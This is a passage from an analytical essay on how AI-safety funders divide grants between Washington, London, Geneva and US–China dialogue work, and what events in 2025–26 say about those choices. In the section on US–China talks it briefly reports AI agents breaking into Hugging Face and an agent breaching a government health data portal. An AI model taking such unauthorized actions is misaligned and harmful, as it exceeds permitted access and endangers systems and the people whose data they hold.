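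Lightcone Commons claims that funders often police their grantees' reputations and associations because they care more about publicity than results. Lightcone was advertising an alternative to those funders, so this is a competitor's opinion. No public record shows a funder turning down a Geneva or dialogue group for political reasons, though a funder would have little reason to publish such a refusal.

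### Tax and legal rules

US tax law makes foreign grants somewhat harder. An American private foundation that funds a foreign charity must usually show that the charity is equivalent to an American public charity or supervise how it spends the money. Individual American donors may not get a tax deduction. Charities avoid much of this by using an American intermediary, as CLTR did when Founders Pledge, Inc. received CLTR's SFF money.

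The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the Simon Institute itself as the receiving charity, so SFF could evidently fund a Geneva organization directly. Its rules are tighter for companies, and it may require those outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to make stricter promises about open-source development, or accept other legal restrictions, to satisfy American charity law and norms. These rules hardly affect policy groups, which are almost all nonprofits.

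Legal rules explain very little of the difference in funding between Washington, London and Geneva. They matter much more for dialogues with China, because SFF's ban on charities in adversarial countries presumably covers Chinese groups. A donor who thought only a deal between Washington and Beijing mattered would still end up funding groups based in the West.

### Reasons that funders publish

A funder's stated reasons are better evidence of its beliefs than its split, because they can separate the chance that a venue matters from the chance that money will help there. The Astralis Foundation's call for work on middle powers is an unusually clear example. Astralis thinks the first AI systems that surpass people at AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China, not from countries like Britain, Japan or Germany. It lists these countries' sources of leverage, including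 their place in the chip supply chain, markets, diplomatic reach and technical talent. It also gives examples of what middle powers have already done, such as the EU's AI Act and a set of research priorities that Singapore drew up with American and Chinese scientists.

In the model's terms, Astralis is saying that *k* is high for these countries even though they won't build the decisive systems. It doesn't compare them with Washington, so we don't know which it rates higher. Hazell, who by then had left Coefficient Giving, drafted the call with Oscar Delaney, and the six advisers include GovAI's Markus Anderljung and Oxford's Robert Trager. Advisers from British institutions would be unlikely to call Britain unimportant, though they may well be right that it matters.

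Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, has also published his priorities, which Liron Shapira, a Main Track evaluator for the 2026 round, summarized in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). Tallinn wants to fund what he calls restrictive efforts, such as speed limits on training runs, liability laws, committees that could veto the release of large models, and global off switches. He also wants to fund constructive efforts for a world in which advanced AI arrives anyway, such as chips that report on their own use or shut down automatically.

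Congress could pass a liability law on its own, but a global off switch would need the consent of at least China and probably many other countries. Tallinn's priorities therefore show which policies he would like, but don't show which governments he expects to adopt them. Someone who had read only the priorities might have expected SFF to recommend a much larger share for UN-facing groups and dialogues in 2025 than it did.

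### Coefficient Giving's 2026 reorganization

Until July 2026, Muehlhauser's AI Governance and Policy team handled both American and international work. The team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to a copy of a Coefficient Giving job advertisement on the jobs site Jobera. The Simon Institute's grant, averaged over its two years, is about 0.5% of that, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's is about 4%.

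Coefficient Giving then gave US AI policy to a new team under Watney, whom Muehlhauser had helped recruit so that he could hand over that work. Muehlhauser renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants, but the funder hopes Watney will eventually handle all of them.

The new structure looks like a move toward Washington. US policy now has its own managing director, who is hiring a team in the capital. Watney's brief includes the funder's government relations and its Abundance and Growth Fund, which works on problems like housing and scientific research. All of this work benefits from people who can get things through Congress, so the structure makes the most sense if the funder plans to do a lot more in American politics. Watney wrote that many of the institutions the country needs for AI "don't exist yet", which implies spending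 money to found them.

The change can also look like a promotion for international work. Before it, a proposal from Geneva competed for the attention of a team that was also responsible for Congress. Now the senior grantmaker who built the funder's AI policy program has international policy in his title and less and less American work. His updated Coefficient Giving profile, *Luke Muehlhauser*, describes his job as leading grantmaking on AI governance and international policy. Williams, the former British civil servant, joined the same team two months before the announcement.

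Both readings could be correct. If the international share of a $140 million budget were 20%, it would come to $28 million. If the budget doubled and the share fell to 15%, international groups would get $42 million, which is half as much again, even as the funder became more focused on Washington. (Coefficient Giving hasn't published the actual shares or the two teams' budgets.)

Another possible explanation is that one person could no longer supervise so much money. Coefficient Giving's description of Watney taking US policy "off his plate" fits this explanation best. If so, the reorganization would show that the funder had outgrown its structure, but it would be little evidence of where the funder expected the world's AI rules to come from. The two teams' hiring and grants over the next year or two should help show which explanation is right. A second hiring round for people with experience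 in Brussels, Geneva or Beijing would be strong evidence for the international explanation.

### Who evaluates at SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 list breaks down each grant by the group of evaluators that recommended it, which Coefficient Giving's database doesn't do. The list gives amounts for SFF's three tracks and for the Synthetic Mean Recommender, called the averaged evaluator below. The table divides the money for the 17 policy organizations counted earlier, and the percentages show how each column's policy money was split.

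| Group | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Averaged evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-facing | $2,158,000 (55%) | $3,289,000 (78%) | $19,000 (3%) | $212,000 (18%) |
| UK-based | $878,000 (22%) | $287,000 (7%) | $515,000 (68%) | $671,000 (55%) |
| UN-facing | $400,000 (10%) | none | none | none |
| Other countries | $484,000 (12%) | $643,000 (15%) | $223,000 (29%) | $328,000 (27%) |

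A donor's split can apparently depend on whom he asks to evaluate the grants. Tallinn provided all the money, yet the Freedom Track gave Washington more than three-quarters of its policy money and the Fairness Track gave it almost nothing. The Simon Institute's whole $400,000 came from the Main Track, while RAND got $749,000 of its $1.02 million from the Freedom Track. GovAI received $318,000 from the Fairness Track, $431,000 from the averaged evaluator and only $7,000 from anyone else.

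The split also depends on how much Tallinn trusts each evaluator. SFF had planned $2–4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness tracks, but the three Freedom evaluators ended up directing $13.99 million and the three Fairness evaluators $1.8 million. That is $4.7 million per evaluator in the Freedom Track, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. Tallinn's own curves for deferring to each evaluator largely determined these amounts. If he had swapped the Freedom and Fairness totals and each track had divided its money in the same proportions, Washington groups would have received about 25% of the policy money instead of 56%. In practice the proportions would have shifted, because a track with eight times as much money would have some left after funding its favorites, but the change would still have been large.

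The tracks' official purposes don't help much in predicting where their money went. According to Shapira, the Fairness Track is supposed to empower the global majority and make AI governance more inclusive. The Simon Institute's training of diplomats from small countries would seem to fit that purpose well, but the track gave it nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that evaluators crossed track boundaries substantially in 2025, which makes the distinctions less meaningful. It is probably better to think of each track as a handful of individuals.

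Some of those individuals have relevant interests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and Main Track evaluator, has written for years about international cooperation on AI, and that interest may have helped the Simon Institute. Outsiders can't check this, because SFF publishes only the track totals and two of the six Main Track evaluators are anonymous.

The breakdown shows which evaluators ended up paying, but others may have been just as keen, because the curves fall whichever evaluator's money arrives. If the Main Track's evaluators met the Simon Institute's needs early in the process, the Fairness Track's evaluators would have had no reason to add more, however much they liked it. Similarly, the averaged evaluator could have favored British groups because other evaluators had already funded the Washington ones. GovAI's large amount from the averaged evaluator also partly reflects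 its matching rate.

More donors may soon rely on evaluators to choose their grants. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (posting as thezvi, 2026) expected the platform's first round to distribute around $20 million. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year could join and follow whichever evaluators they liked, or bring their own. A donor's split between Washington and Geneva would then mostly reflect their choice of evaluators, who might disagree with the donor about international coordination or never have discussed it with them.

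Evaluators could clear up some of this by publishing their own curves from before and after the group's discussions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows this as long as they protect the identities of anonymous colleagues and the privacy of applicants. A published curve would show how much an evaluator valued the first dollar to the Simon Institute and how quickly that value fell, so readers could tell a low opinion of the institute from a belief that it needed little money. The first-dollar value would still combine *p* and *k*. To separate them, the evaluator would have to state how likely she thought the UN was to matter.

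## Have events since 2025 favored one choice?

Events since 2025 have favored Washington over Geneva as a place to work, because the US government has rejected UN governance of AI and opened its own talks with China. But Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and the binding American rules came from state governments, which weakens the case for Washington. California's law is also the only event in the table in which donor-funded policy groups had a formal, public role.

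| Event | What it commits anyone to | Donor-funded policy groups on record |
|---|---|---|
| US rejection of UN control over AI, September 2025 | nothing | none known |
| California's frontier AI law, September 2025 | safety plans and incident reports, with fines | Encode, Secure AI Project |
| Security Council briefing by AI company heads, September 2026 | nothing | none known |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | further talks | none known |
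| White House accord, September 2026 | voluntary promises | none known |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | nothing in writing | none known |

### The American refusal at the UN

On 23 September 2025 Trump proposed to the General Assembly an AI system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and said he hoped the UN would help. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration objected to governing AI through the UN but did not reject all international work on AI.

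The United States has not softened its position since it voted against the UN's scientific panel in early 2026. At the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good" and said its few bad elements needed watching. At the same meeting, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

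These events support Muehlhauser's judgment in 2023 that no new multilateral agreement looked feasible. They also count against the theory that large states find shared standards harder to ignore as more countries adopt them, since broad support for the panel did not persuade the United States to back it. But that theory concerns change over decades, so two years is a short test.

The UN can still bring people together to discuss AI. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that they described AI as a possible risk to everyone. Few other forums include American, Chinese and Russian diplomats. But a briefing doesn't commit anyone to anything, and the two companies made promises at the White House six days later.

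China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral rules for military AI and a UN role in making them, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The UN's two new AI bodies could not work on these rules because their mandates exclude military uses. China may also find it easy to support a process that the United States has already refused to join.

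The same visit produced evidence against the theory that American rules reach abroad. Dutch limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China are a standard example of an ally following Washington, but in Beijing the Dutch foreign minister said that export controls were his own country's decision and that a US bill to tighten them should not pass. His statement suggests that an ally that accepted one set of American controls may not accept the next.

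### The US–China channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the date of the next round as "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November.

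China and the United States have already held a first round of AI dialogue, during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. So trade negotiators run the AI dialogue. They are senior and meet often, but scientists' dialogues were mainly designed to reach other people.

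UDN reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the second round. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the round as upcoming and suggested that it discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place on the 27th. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the White House's looser wording would let it count that meeting as the promised exchange, but the separate date for the second round suggests that the negotiators didn't see it that way.

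The channel was still mostly a plan. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would define an incident, which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

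### What the talks say about the theories

If unofficial talks among experts help prepare governments for official ones, the official talks should take up subjects the experts covered earlier, and they did. In Venice in 2024, scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked for incident reporting and proof of safety before deployment. Bessent expected the November talks to cover testing before release and keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

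The match is less impressive than it looks. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. After these incidents, officials could have thought of a hotline without ever hearing of the Venice statement. Keeping humans in command also has an official precedent, since Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

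The closest link between a grant and the proposed incident line involves the Institute for Security and Technology, the California nonprofit where Founders Pledge funded a pilot for US–China talks. The institute has a crisis communications project, CATALINK, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written by three of its staff, discusses the line. The article came out as the September summit ended, after US officials had announced the plan, so it can't have produced the announcement. Earlier private advice might have contributed, but only the officials would know.

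The opening of talks fits the theory of negotiating from a lead fairly well. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in foreign data centers, and Xi still met Trump three days later.

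The secure-lead theory has a worse record on what a leader does with the lead. Anthropic argued that a secure lead would make the American government less afraid to regulate. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump gave his wish to preserve that lead as a reason not to add guardrails. Defenders could say the lead is still too small. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made a related point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, saying that China is close enough to believe it can catch up and that the September results may be near the most the relationship can bear. But if defenders explain every disappointing result by the lead's size, they need to specify how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months at least makes the claim checkable.

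The channel also depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on. Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident that a company hasn't reported. So even a donor who cares only about a deal with China has a reason to fund work on American incident reporting, which is probably the best argument from recent events for Washington grants.

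### An understanding that nobody wrote down

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but he left the scope unclear. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of launching a "major military operation". Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

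VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and mentioned no military limits. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

This gives some support to the bilateral route, since two leaders agreed in an hour on something a large negotiation might take years to discuss, but a written agreement would be much stronger support. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Participants in an unofficial dialogue could write those scenarios cheaply with Chinese colleagues, and officials now have a use for them.

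Keeping the AI dialogue inside the trade talks gave it senior attention, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt it. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

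The accord shows why funders care about Washington, since no one in London or Geneva could have brought those six companies into one agreement in an afternoon. It also shows how little of that power the federal government has turned into law. The Biden White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and three years later its successor was asking for voluntary commitments again. Funders who expected expert advice to Congress to lead to legislation haven't seen it yet, although the Republican losses in the November 2026 midterms will change who sits in the next Congress.

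The accord's content is easier to credit to the companies than to any think tank. Amodei called for outside evaluators 17 days before the signing, and Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Researchers at GovAI and many other places had been recommending outside audits for years by then, so a grantee and a dozen other groups could all truthfully say that the accord contains their recommendation.

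### The laws that passed in the states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act exactly a year before the accord. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The act also protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

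New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

These laws support the theory of home-country leverage, though "home" can be a state. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and a company won't give up the Californian market to avoid publishing a safety plan. The laws also support the idea that rules spread by example. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law, she presented it as building on California's framework. This is the legal half of the Brussels Effect, operating between two states whose lawmakers share a language, a legal system and a set of companies.

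The grant record is better here than anywhere else. In California, outside groups can officially sponsor a bill, which usually means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the act, named Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security Action California as its sponsors. SFF recommended grants to Encode and the Secure AI Project in 2025. The funding tables above count both groups as Washington-facing, so some of the money listed as Washington funding went to groups working in Sacramento. SFF doesn't publish payment dates, and some of the money may have arrived after the campaign.

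Sponsorship still doesn't prove that the sponsors made the difference. Wiener's previous frontier AI bill, SB 1047, had two of the same sponsors, Encode and Economic Security Action California, along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency and incident reporting. The 2025 bill followed that advice and dropped most of what the industry had disliked, and Anthropic endorsed it. Encode sponsored both bills, so its sponsorship can't explain why one was vetoed and the other became law, though it may explain why there was a second bill.

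The federal government can still undo state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Groups that lobby Congress not to override the states are protecting the only binding frontier AI rules in the country. If they succeed, the law doesn't change, so their funders have almost no visible result to point to.

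### Why credit is hard to assign

A venue can matter a great deal even if a grant there achieves nothing. Trump's meetings with Xi clearly mattered for the incident channel, but this doesn't show that any dialogue grant had an effect on it.

Part of the trouble is that the most visible successes are often the ones most likely to have happened anyway. In an invented example, a funder thinks it's 50–50 whether a grantee is any good, and a US–China hotline after the Hugging Face attack had a 70% chance of happening without a good grantee and 75% with one. When the hotline is announced, the funder's confidence should rise from 50% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.70), or about 52%. If the chances had instead been 5% without a good grantee and 15% with one, success would raise the funder's confidence to 75%. But failure, the far more likely outcome, would lower it only to 47%, so most of the time the funder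 would learn very little.

The evidence that would separate these cases is mostly private. Advisers to officials often promise confidentiality, and an official has little reason to tell a reporter that a nonprofit wrote the paragraph. Grantees will talk, but they have a reason to exaggerate their influence because they need their grants renewed. Even an honest grantee can overrate its influence, because it sees its own meetings with an official but not the official's other meetings.

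Also, nobody can observe how the September summit would have gone without the Institute for Security and Technology, or the California campaign without Encode. The two California bills come closer to a comparison than most events do, but they differed in content and timing, and the technology had changed between them.

### What a usable test would look like

Tracing a policy text to its source works best when the evaluator starts before the text exists, which is still possible for the US–China incident channel. An evaluator could collect every interested group's proposals, with dates, on the definition of an incident, the threshold for an alert and the staffing at each end. If the governments publish terms, the evaluator should look for unusual choices, because a duty to report "serious incidents" could have come from anyone. A particular threshold, such as an agent spending more than 24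 hours inside another country's network, would point to its source if only one group had suggested it.

Copied words can still mislead, because an official may borrow a grantee's language to justify something already decided. Interviews can help if the grantee doesn't choose the people. The evaluator should pick names from delegation lists and committee staff directories, including some officials who never met the grantee. Before mentioning any organization, the evaluator should ask each person whose advice changed their mind. If a third of them name the grantee, that is far better evidence than a testimonial on its website.

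UN-facing groups could test their training with a randomized trial, but funders seem not to have used this advantage. A Washington group that advises three senators on one bill has no similar option. Many small missions in Geneva could benefit from the same training, so the Simon Institute could allocate places by lottery whenever a course has more applicants than seats. An evaluator who didn't know which missions had won places could then compare the applicants' statements at the Global Dialogue. This would show whether the training changes what delegations say, though not whether the UN changes what companies do.

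A $40,000 evaluation, however, would equal a tenth of SFF's 2025 recommendation for the Simon Institute but only about a third of one percent of Coefficient Giving's two-year grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It would make more sense for funders to pay for one study covering several UN-facing and dialogue groups. A nearly free first step would be for Longview to publish its numerical predictions once a grant ended, so outsiders could see how often it had been right about each venue.
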